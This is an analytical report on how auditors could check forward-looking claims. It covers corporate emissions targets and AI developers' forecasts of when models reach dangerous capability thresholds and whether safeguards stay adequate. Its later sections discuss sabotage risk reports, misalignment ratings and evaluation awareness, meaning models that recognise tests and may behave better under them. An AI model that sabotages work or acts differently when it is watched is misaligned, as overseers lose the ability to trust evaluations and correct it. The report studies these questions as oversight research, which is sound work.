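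A higher level of assurance does not always increase investors' trust. Wei Chen, Kerry Humphreys and Ken Trotman showed 600 investors a fictional company's results, in a study that appears in Zhou, Simnett and colleagues (2025), *USYD-Deakin-AUASB Sustainability Assurance Research Workshop*. When the company had missed its profit target, a higher level of assurance on its emissions did not affect its managers' credibility or people's willingness to invest. When it had met its profit target and had just met its emissions target, cutting emissions by 4.02 percent against a target of 4 percent, reasonable assurance (the higher level) increased both. Investors seem to value a closer check most when a result looks suspiciously convenient.

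None of these sustainability experiments measured whether people believed that a company would meet an assured target. *Get ready for ISSA 5000*, an article in ACCA's AB magazine, warns that readers may take forward-looking information as "predictive or guaranteed". This worry is plausible, but no experiment seems to have tested it directly. Researchers could easily do so by showing three groups the same 2030 target, with no assurance, limited assurance or reasonable assurance, and asking each group how likely the company is to meet it.

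If readers do misunderstand, more explanation might not solve the problem. *Climate Pledges and Greenwashing* tested whether giving US residents more information about companies' net-zero and carbon-neutral pledges helped them, in studies of 300 and 1,500 people and an eye-tracking study of 500. Its subtitle, "Information Provision Does Not Work", summarizes the result. Consumers have less reason than investors to study a pledge, but the result suggests that a paragraph about inherent limitations may not be enough.

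### What a record of past forecasts adds

A single assurance report doesn't include an error rate. Readers can't tell from "nothing has come to our attention" whether similar forecasts usually miss by 2 percent or 20. Seeing one outcome helps little, since it may be luck. A series of forecasts and outcomes can show how large a company's errors are and whether they tend to go in the same direction.

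Suppose the delivery company's last five emissions forecasts were 6, 9, 7, 10 and 8 percent below its actual emissions. If it were equally likely to forecast too high or too low each year, the chance of five low forecasts in a row would be 1 in 32. The forecasts were on average 8 percent below actual emissions, so a reader could adjust this year's forecast of 34,000 tonnes to about 37,000 (34,000 ÷ 0.92) without knowing which assumptions were too favourable.

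Investors may already do something similar with profit forecasts. In *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, Rogers and Stocken (2002) studied how the bias in these forecasts varies with managers' incentives. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the market's later response was consistent with investors eventually noticing and correcting for the bias in forecasts of bad news. The dissertation *Credibility of annual management earnings forecasts* notes that markets may respond as strongly to unverified forecasts as to verified information. One likely reason is that a company's annual accounts soon show whether its forecast was accurate, a check that climate targets lack when nobody reports the outcome.

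A record of forecasts is only useful if it is complete. If the delivery company could delete its worst forecasts, as 320 companies in effect did with their 2020 targets, the remaining ones would make it look more accurate than it was. Each forecast also needs a date, a precise measure and a deadline, and the company must not change how it calculates the figures afterwards without restating the earlier ones. Assurers could check all of this more reliably than they can check assumptions about 2040. The Australian standard's compulsory review of earlier financial forecasts would be a good model.

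Companies that set distant targets build up a track record slowly. A net-zero target for 2040 can't be fully checked until that year, when the managers who set it will probably have left. Annual milestones help, but a company that leaves the hardest cuts until the end can meet every early milestone and still miss the target. By contrast, an AI developer that forecasts capabilities a few months ahead could build up a useful track record within a couple of years.

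Past forecast errors are also a poor guide when conditions change. If the delivery company has always bought a few vans a year and now plans to replace 3,000, its current budget is better evidence of whether it can do so than five accurate past forecasts.

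## Developers' forecasts of AI capabilities

An AI developer can build a record of capability forecasts only by publishing them. Developers have so far published few forecasts with dates, although a European code of practice commits its signatories to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk.

### What the EU's code asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only the most capable models. A developer that signs it normally divides each major risk, such as help with biological weapons, into tiers according to what a model can do. These tiers, which work like capability thresholds, must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the developer's model can do now.

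For each risk that has tiers, the developer estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached (Measure 1.1). It can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on estimates it produces with other developers. It must justify the estimate, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

This is close to what ISAE 3400 requires of a company that forecasts its profits. The developer also has to look ahead in other documents:

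- At least once a year, it assesses whether its safety framework suits the way it expects to develop and use models over the next 12 months (Measure 1.3).
- Before it releases a model, it describes how more advanced models may differ from current ones, and what it plans to do to develop the model further over the next six months (Measure 7.3).
- It also states the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable "would no longer hold" (Measure 7.2).

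The last item may be the most useful to an assurer, because a condition can be checked without predicting when it will occur.

The weak point is that Measure 1.1 does not require the developer to publish old estimates beside the results, although the developer must allow for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when it sets its safety margin (Measure 4.1). The developer gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework, so the office may receive estimates that the public never sees. The office may also struggle to judge them. The experts who chaired the drafting warned in July 2025 that it seemed to lack the capacity to follow trends at the frontier of AI. In their statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they wrote that following these trends was "nobody's job" and asked for a dedicated foresight unit.

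### What developers have published

Developers' published safety frameworks give few dates for future capabilities. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), xAI follows the steps of the EU code closely and lists "forecasting of general trends" among its sources of information, but does not estimate when it will reach a higher tier. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no section on timelines either. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework that developers can use as a template, which includes a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

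Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the thresholds. Setting them requires a forecast of how much a model could improve between assessments, but readers can't see what rate of progress Google assumes.

Anthropic has published more forecasts, in several places and with varying precision. In a note on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks "inside the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed". The last clause is a capability forecast, but it is made as an aside, and "may" could mean a probability of 10 percent or 70 percent.

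The Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* describes three scenarios for AI that designs and trains its own successors. Scenarios are closer to projections than to forecasts, and readers can easily draw predictions from them that the developer did not make. The Council on Foreign Relations' commentary on the report, *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, predicts that innovation will take "literally seconds" instead of months, but acknowledges that Anthropic did not discuss this.

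Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, contains a more precise forecast. Anthropic was assessing whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The model had already reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one set of internal tests. In another it scored 0.613. Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if the score had been below 0.6. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on a survey. It asked 16 technical staff whether, with better tools, the model had more than a 50 percent chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none thought so.

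Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving. Its best estimate, held with low confidence, was that progress had been "relatively steady" for about a year. By August, its next risk report had noted signs of acceleration in its models' ability to do automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A LessWrong post, *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026), adds that the report showed capabilities growing faster than linearly, although Anthropic judged that progress had not reached its threshold of twice the pace from before AI helped with the work.

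In April 2026, Anthropic issued what it described as a clarification: that threshold meant a doubling in the overall progress of AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. Readers could have understood it either way. The staff surveyed for the February report had estimated how much more productive Opus 4.6 made them, and the median answer was 100 percent, or a doubling. If the threshold had concerned productivity, Anthropic might already have reached it by these estimates, though the estimates may be wrong. An assurer would need to settle which definition applied before judging whether a forecast of this threshold was reasonable.

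### An outside review of the three-month forecast

METR examined Anthropic's February claim much as an assurer would. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this.

Most of its objections concerned the survey. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have been the same if all 16 had believed there was a 40 percent chance. Five of them had chosen a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant but did not do the same with staff who gave reassuring answers, so this could have pushed answers in only one direction. One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic had defined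 it. The survey also asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged staff to play down what the model could do.

METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance". It also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it, for instance if models ran every experiment while people still chose the research direction. A forecast of when AI will automate all research would then give the wrong date for the danger.

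METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of later events. By the time it finished its review in April, the public had been using the model for months, and METR knew of no credible report that the model had automated a risky field of science. METR had also run its own tests of the model. Anthropic's conclusion therefore looked right, but in February its published evidence had not been good enough to show this. The careless manager's emissions forecast also lacked good enough evidence when it was made.

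The review is also more open than an ordinary assurance report. METR listed the objections it had dropped because it expected Anthropic to correct its text, so readers can see what the review changed. But Anthropic had the right to veto publication, which an independent assurer could not accept. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR wants to limit such rights to redactions in future. The August report seems to have had less scrutiny. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the trust overseeing Anthropic could have requested an external review but had not done so.

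### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Besides surveys of staff, forecasts can draw on measurements of how long a task a model can complete, which is METR's best-known method. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long their successful attempts take, and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's "50 percent time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes about half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may itself spend more or less than two hours on a task that takes a person two hours.

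According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper, the horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3, both from 2025. It doubled roughly every seven months. If that pace continues, anyone can calculate when a model will reach a given horizon:

> months remaining = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

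The logarithm counts the doublings that remain. Going from 10 hours to 40 takes two doublings, or 14 months at seven months each.

The result depends heavily on which models the forecaster includes. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones, and put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post about the same update, puts growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year, which implies doubling every 3.6 months. Its author expects progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but they can't keep this up once it takes a large share of their budgets.

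*WeirdML Time Horizons*, an independent estimate that uses a different set of machine-learning tasks, finds a doubling time of 4.8 months (uncertainty interval 3.8 to 5.8), which is fairly close to METR's. But it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, while METR measured 14.5 hours (870 minutes). Because the horizon depends so much on the benchmark, a developer that sets a threshold in hours has to state which benchmark it uses.

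The developer also has to show that the test resembles the work that matters. Benchmark tasks are well defined and have answers that someone can score, so a model that can complete long benchmark tasks may still be unable to do long, ambiguous work. Anthropic's staff said that Opus 4.6 could not manage a week of ambiguous work by itself.

### Composite trends and expert forecasts

Most benchmarks are useful for only one to three years before models approach the maximum score, according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, which allows comparisons between old and new models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Non-reasoning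 models improved by only 6 points a year.

A forecaster who extends the trend line has to assume that nothing of similar importance will happen again. The scoring method must also stay consistent. In 2026 Epoch AI began using each model's best result across all settings, according to AIgazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*. This is reasonable, but anyone comparing an old forecast with a new score has to recalculate one of them, as a company must when it changes how it counts emissions.

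The index also does not directly measure particular dangers. A score of 174 does not show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, so a developer would need separate evidence to predict from the general trend when a model will reach a given threshold.

Experts can consider what a trend line leaves out, such as new regulations or a shortage of chips. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a large panel of experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A developer that consulted only three experts could therefore pick ones whose forecasts were close to the date it wanted, so an assurer would need to know how it chose them.

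### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often expected progress to be slower than it was, though not on every measure. Forecasts made one year ahead have the most encouraging record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the best model scored 40.7 percent. The best score when the forecasting questions were written was 2 percent, or 24 percent counting o3. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the median forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

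Longer-term forecasts were less accurate. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them experts and others "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. Its follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers 38 questions with answers by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts had given probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent to the progress that occurred on three benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

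None of those probabilities is absurd on its own, since events with a 25 percent chance happen regularly, but the pattern across questions is more worrying. In a separate study of biological risks, the institute found that AI had crossed a critical threshold in early 2025, although most experts had not expected this until 2030. Their forecast was wrong by about five years, and it resembles a developer's claim about a capability threshold more closely than any benchmark score does.

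Even forecasts by specialists who follow the trend closely can become outdated within weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a METR researcher's forecasts for 2026, which already felt "much too conservative" to her about a month after she made them. When she made them, the best measured time horizon was about five hours, and the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached 14.5 hours in February.

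The Epoch index stayed on its trend for longer. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, and Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that this beat the earlier trend. As a rough check, a line that starts at o1-mini's score of 136.6 in September 2024 and rises by 14 points a year reaches about 167 by 9 November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored seven points above that line, putting it half a year ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied its score about a week later, which makes a measurement error less likely, but two models are too few to establish a new trend.

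These examples are not a random sample, and people may be more likely to write about surprises than about forecasts that went well. Other predictions have overestimated progress, or may yet prove to have done so. Murphy and colleagues note that nearly all the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But several forecasts have put a danger too far in the future, and those errors matter most here.

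### A claim that a threshold is at least 18 months away

Suppose a developer makes this statement on 1 March 2027:

> None of our models will be able to do a month of AI research unaided for at least 18 months.

The developer defines the threshold as a 50 percent time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, on a named set of research tasks. Its best model has a horizon of 20 hours, so three doublings remain (to 40, 80 and 160 hours). The developer assumes each doubling takes seven months, for a total of 21 months, then subtracts three months as a safety margin, leaving 18.

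An assurer could accept this claim for checking under ISSA 5000, because two assurers who ran the same tests should get similar answers. An assurer might not accept a vaguer threshold. For example, one of Google's critical levels is reached when AI has caused progress to accelerate "substantially" from historical rates, and assurers could disagree about what counts as substantial.

The assurer recalculates the 21 months and finds no mistake. Almost everything then depends on the doubling time:

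| Doubling time | Basis | Time to threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend | 21 months |
| 6 months | Slowest pace at which the claim fails if progress is any faster | 18 months |
| 4.8 months | WeirdML | 14 months |
| 4.3 months | METR's trend since 2023 | 13 months |
| 4 months | Round figure for recent progress | 12 months |
| 3.6 months | Growth of tenfold a year | 11 months |

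The doubling time is a significant assumption because published evidence supports both seven months and four, and switching from seven to four brings the threshold forward by nine months and makes the claim false. A small error in the current horizon matters much less. If the horizon were 22 hours instead of 20, the threshold would arrive about a month earlier at the developer's pace. But measurement errors can be large, and WeirdML's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 22 to 62 hours, a difference of one and a half doublings, or six months if each doubling takes four.

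Under the rule for reasonable assurance (146R), the assurer could begin by testing the developer's work. It could ask why the developer chose a trend that goes back to 2019 when recent models have improved faster. The developer might have a good reason. It knows its own computing budget, and its internal results could support a slower pace if it has nearly exhausted the gains from reinforcement learning. Without such evidence, the choice looks convenient, since the developer can postpone expensive safeguards if it forecasts reaching the threshold later.

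The assurer would also compare the claim with what the developer tells others. If the developer's investor presentation forecasts automated researchers within a year, but its claim assumes slower progress, the developer is using one forecast to raise money and another to reassure regulators. The delivery company used two forecasts of its parcel numbers in the same way.

A constant doubling time is an assumption. If AI helps to build better AI, each doubling might take less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last. The three doublings then take 6, 5.4 and 4.9 months, or about 16 months in total instead of 18, and a claim that would only just hold at a steady pace fails.

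If the assurer thought a slowdown was plausible, its independent range would run from about 11 to 21 months. The developer's claim of "at least 18 months" is a minimum, so the assurer should compare it with the lower end of the range. Checking that 18 months lies inside the range would be a fair test only if it were a single best estimate. If the assurer gave a one-in-four chance to a doubling time of seven months and the remaining chance to one of four to five months, the claim would have only a one-in-four chance of being true. On this evidence the developer could say "at least 11 months", or publish the whole range with the doubling time used for each end.

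Outside forecasters can help with such a range. FutureSearch's *Anthropic ASL-4 determination by May 2027*, for instance, considers when Anthropic will move to its next tier of safeguards. This is slightly different from forecasting capabilities, because a company can strengthen its safeguards early as a precaution.

**Later events** can invalidate the claim before the assurer signs the report. Suppose the assurer plans to report on 1 May, and on 20 April the developer finishes a new model with a horizon of 40 hours, two doublings short of the threshold. Even at the developer's assumed rate of seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach the threshold in June 2028, contradicting the claim by more than two months of its 18-month period.

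One release can mislead, however. akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, calculates that METR's measured horizon rose from 394 minutes for GPT-5.2 to 870 minutes for Opus 4.6 in 56 days, a doubling time of 49 days. But Opus 4.6 was within the normal scatter around the long-run trend, so an assurer should not conclude from it that the horizon will double every seven weeks. If the assurer decided that half of the jump was noise, two and a half doublings would remain and, at seven months each, the claim would just hold.

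Release dates are also a poor guide to what a developer knows. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had built, but did not plan to release, a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. An outsider who relied on public benchmarks would not have known about this model. An assurer should ask for test results from every model the developer has trained, including unfinished ones.

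The assurer in this example should ask the developer to change "at least 18 months". If the developer refuses and provides no evidence of a slowdown, the assurer should give a qualified or adverse conclusion. An assurer giving only limited assurance might never test the doubling time.

### Whether progress is too irregular to forecast

A sceptic could argue that no developer has a reasonable basis for dates like these. Reasoning models changed the trend in 2024, experts' forecasts of a biological threshold were wrong by years, and a single release can more than double the measured horizon. Anthropic had this problem with an early version of its safety policy, which included a buffer meant to allow for a sixfold scale-up of a model between tests. In 2024 the company acknowledged that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on rough ones. Under ISAE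 3400, a forecast should end where management no longer has a reasonable basis for its assumptions, and for AI that point might be only a few months away.

This is a good argument against exact dates and confident minimums. It is weaker against ranges, because irregular progress can be a reason to publish a wider range instead of none. Readers can also check ranges over time. If a developer publishes 20 ranges and gives each a 90 percent chance of containing the result, about 18 should contain it. If only 12 do, the ranges are too narrow. A developer that covered four risks every six months would publish 20 ranges in two and a half years. These would be weaker evidence than 20 independent forecasts, because a single breakthrough could make several wrong at once. Readers would also have to consider the width of the ranges, since a range from three months to ten years would nearly always be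 right but would be too wide to be useful.

Triggers require less foresight because nobody has to know when they will be met. The developer in the example could promise to withdraw its estimate and run a full assessment as soon as any model reached a horizon of 40 hours. An assurer can check whether the developer ran its tests on time and acted on the results.

But the developer still has to decide how early the trigger should come. An alert at 80 hours, one doubling below the threshold, would give four months' warning if the doubling time were four months. If progress were as fast as the step to Opus 4.6, it would give seven weeks, and a developer that tested every three months could miss the alert. An alert at 40 hours would give 14 weeks even at that speed, just enough for quarterly tests.

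An assurer could compare a developer's testing schedule with the fastest recent progress and object if the tests were too far apart, without having to decide when models will reach the threshold. By this measure, six months between tests is too long. If models' time horizons double every four months, they nearly triple in six. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in 2024 to avoid rushed evaluations, in a policy it has since replaced.

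## Developers' claims that AI safeguards will stay adequate

Knowing when models will become dangerous only helps if the developer's safeguards are good enough by then. Developers make three different claims about their safeguards, sometimes on the same page:

- **The safeguards are adequate now.** An assurer can test this much as they would test last year's emissions.
- **They will stay adequate for some time.** This depends on what attackers do and how models change, so it is a projection, whether or not the developer lists its assumptions.
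- **Stronger safeguards will be ready when more capable models need them.** This is a target, and the developer's programme of work is its transition plan.

A developer can be right that its safeguards are adequate now even if they will soon stop being adequate. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

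### How long each claim lasts

| Claim | Period | What it depends on | When the developer revisits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic expects its safeguards against weapons misuse to remain sufficient | No end date | Attackers not outpacing its improvements | In each risk report, every three to six months |
| Anthropic rates the risk from its models | Models in use on a "coverage date" | Later models not adding significantly more risk | In the next report, or sooner for a much riskier model |
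| Anthropic expects to meet most of its safety goals before AI can automate research | Possibly only until early 2027 | Its teams finishing on time | Whenever it changes a goal |
| OpenAI will not release a "High" model until it has reduced the risks enough | Until release | OpenAI's judgment of what is enough | Before each step towards release |
| A developer under the EU code finds a model's risks acceptable, with a safety margin | As long as its reasons hold | The size of the margin | When a condition it has listed occurs |

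The first row concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its current protections for these models. These protections include classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers, and continual searches for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

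In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises that these protections will be at least as rigorous as they are today. It hopes and expects them to remain sufficient, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

Anthropic thus promises effort and only expects an effect. An assurer can check the effort, for example by running the same tests on this year's classifiers and last year's. The delivery company could make the same distinction by promising to spend a fixed sum on electric vans every year without promising a level of emissions. The distinction is honest, but readers could easily miss it because "at least as rigorous" sounds like "at least as effective". If attackers improve and the safeguards don't, the safeguards can be as rigorous as before but less effective.

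An assurer would also have trouble with the criteria. Anthropic's test for adequate safeguards is whether a developer can make "a strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely on what good risk assessment looks like. Earlier versions of the policy listed controls for future levels of capability, which an assurer could have checked one by one, but the company found the lists too rigid. Unlike a list, an argument can adapt to new threats, but two competent assurers could read the same argument and disagree about whether it was strong.

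### How old a risk report can get

Anthropic's risk reports give its evidence and rating for each major danger. The company publishes one every three to six months, and each describes its models as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. The information in a report can therefore be about seven months old by the time the next one comes out. If models' time horizons double every four months, they would more than triple over those seven months.

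Anthropic reduces this problem by publishing updates between reports. It publishes an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. That determination could come long after staff begin using the model, so an assurer could compare the two dates.

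Each report must also describe noteworthy changes in the company's safeguards since the previous report, so readers can see whether earlier statements held up. Some of those statements did not hold up. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the company's four risk ratings had worsened by August, though neither was higher than "low". The rating for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, went from "very low" to "low". The rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons worsened after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed.

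Anthropic last changed the goals in its roadmap in October, but the page still describes the risk of catastrophic sabotage by a model as "very low (though not negligible)", under a heading dated 22 February. An assurer who compared the roadmap with the August report would ask the company to update that passage or mark it as historical.

### An argument in eight claims

The August report is easier to examine than most statements about the future because it breaks Anthropic's case on misalignment into eight numbered claims. Two of them concern severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have this problem (Claim 3), and "somewhat likely" that other measures would prevent a catastrophe if they did (Claim 6).

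Most of the reassurance therefore comes from Claim 3. Suppose, for illustration, that "very unlikely" means 2 percent and that the other measures would work 60 percent of the time. The chance of an unprevented catastrophe is then 0.8 percent (0.02 × 0.4). If the next model raised the 2 percent to 6 percent and everything else stayed the same, the chance would be 2.4 percent.

It is a significant assumption that the first figure will hold for the next model. Anthropic supports Claim 3 partly with its experience of earlier models, but it lists among the limitations of its argument that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". This is a caveat to a claim about July's models, but it could be decisive for a claim about next year's, because experience with earlier models is useful only if the new ones resemble them.

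*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, points out that Anthropic formalises its threat models for automated research and weapons much less than its model for misalignment. An assurer could not test Anthropic's arguments about those two risks claim by claim, as it could with misalignment.

The most valuable part of a developer's risk report for an assurer would be a list of observations that should change the developer's mind. Anthropic's risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on such observations and another on extrapolating to future models. Together they fill about one of the report's nearly 60 pages. That seems too little, since readers would use this part to decide when to stop relying on the rest of the report.

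### Conditions and safety margins

OpenAI's rule on "High" models allows release only once safeguards are ready, so the company does not have to predict when that will be. How strict this condition is depends on who applies it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. An assurer could at least check whether the leaders had overruled the group.

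OpenAI is also moving towards safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power do not face to the same degree. This added complexity is also a reason not to extend one model's safety case to the next model.

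By November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. Some of what the paper describes is easy to check. For example, it reports that OpenAI can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and an assurer could test this by giving the order and timing the result.

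Reviewing a safety case at each step up to a model's release is sensible, but those reviews stop once the model is released. The model may stay on the market for a year while people keep looking for jailbreaks, and by then the evidence in its safety case reflects what attackers could do before release. A safety case therefore needs an expiry date, or a review triggered by new attacks, as well as a review before release.

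The EU's code of practice handles the uncertainty by requiring developers that have signed it to leave a safety margin when they decide that a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, errors in the assessment, and safeguards that fail or that people get around. These are the right things to allow for, but the code does not set the size of the margin. Anthropic's trouble with its old sixfold buffer suggests that developers may find it hard to justify any particular number.

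### Whether stronger safeguards will be ready in time

Anthropic's roadmap contains the clearest public example of the third claim. The company thinks its models could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have accomplished most of its roadmap goals by then.

An assurer can compare that expectation with the deadlines on the same page. Anthropic aims to automate its investigations of attacks and have comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development by 1 January 2027. But its broad programme to harden its systems against theft and sabotage is not due to finish until 1 July 2027. If models reached the threshold in February 2027, that programme might not be finished for another five months.

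The forecast is not a misstatement, because Anthropic wrote "most" and did not name the hardening programme among the goals it expects to have met. It resembles the delivery company's plan to replace 3,000 vans with a budget for 1,200. An assurer could reasonably ask Anthropic to list, next to the forecast, the safeguards that might not be ready.

Anthropic's record on earlier goals is unusually easy to follow because its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and deadline of each goal the company has completed or changed.

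| Goal | First deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic then decided not to set a follow-up goal |
| First phase of research on working in isolated networks | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September; "broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
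| Audit models and training data against Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired on 19 October |

This is much better than what happened to companies' emissions targets for 2020, nearly a third of which disappeared without a reported outcome. Anthropic also explains that it moved the second deadline because it wanted the same people to work on the hardening programme, and that it stopped routine checks of its training data because they found nothing that other reviews had missed.

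However, Anthropic grades itself, and phrases like "broadly achieved the substantive components" are loose enough to allow a generous grade. An assurer could grade the goals independently without knowing the future.

The archive includes Anthropic's stated confidence in some of its goals. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" in the jailbreak goal, which it met almost three months early. It had "high confidence" in the parts of its alignment audits that did not involve looking inside the model, but later reported that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. Two cases are too few to judge how well the company's confidence matches its results.

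Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. GovAI explains that Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that a company that paused alone could fall behind less careful rivals. Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards. Under the current policy, it promises to delay in narrower circumstances, for instance if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also remains free to pause whenever it thinks best.

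Anthropic used some of that freedom in November. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company was holding back its newest model to give researchers time to build new protections. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

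The protections were not ready when the model was, so in that sense the third claim had failed, but customers were not affected because the release was delayed. This is a good argument for tying a release to conditions rather than a target date. Release conditions work less well against dangers that begin inside the company, since a model that staff already use can sabotage their work or speed up research whether or not Anthropic ever sells it.

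### What METR's reviews covered

METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports are the closest thing to assurance on claims like these. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and its assessments had become "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised to write a sabotage report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

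An earlier pilot covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, and that this assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. Anthropic thus stated the limits within which its conclusion should hold, as a developer making a projection should. METR received the report both with and without redactions.

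METR (2026) reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 with access to the unredacted text and other materials. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It also found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

METR's main disagreement was about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested that there might be more. It was also concerned about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, which weakens the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2026 that in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested.

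If tests before release become less reliable, developers will have to rely more on monitoring models in use and investigating incidents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, examines whether these forms of oversight can keep working as models become more capable. For an assurer, the quality of the evidence depends on a significant assumption about how common evaluation awareness is, meaning how often models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic also treats this as an assumption, and its August report lists the possibility that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

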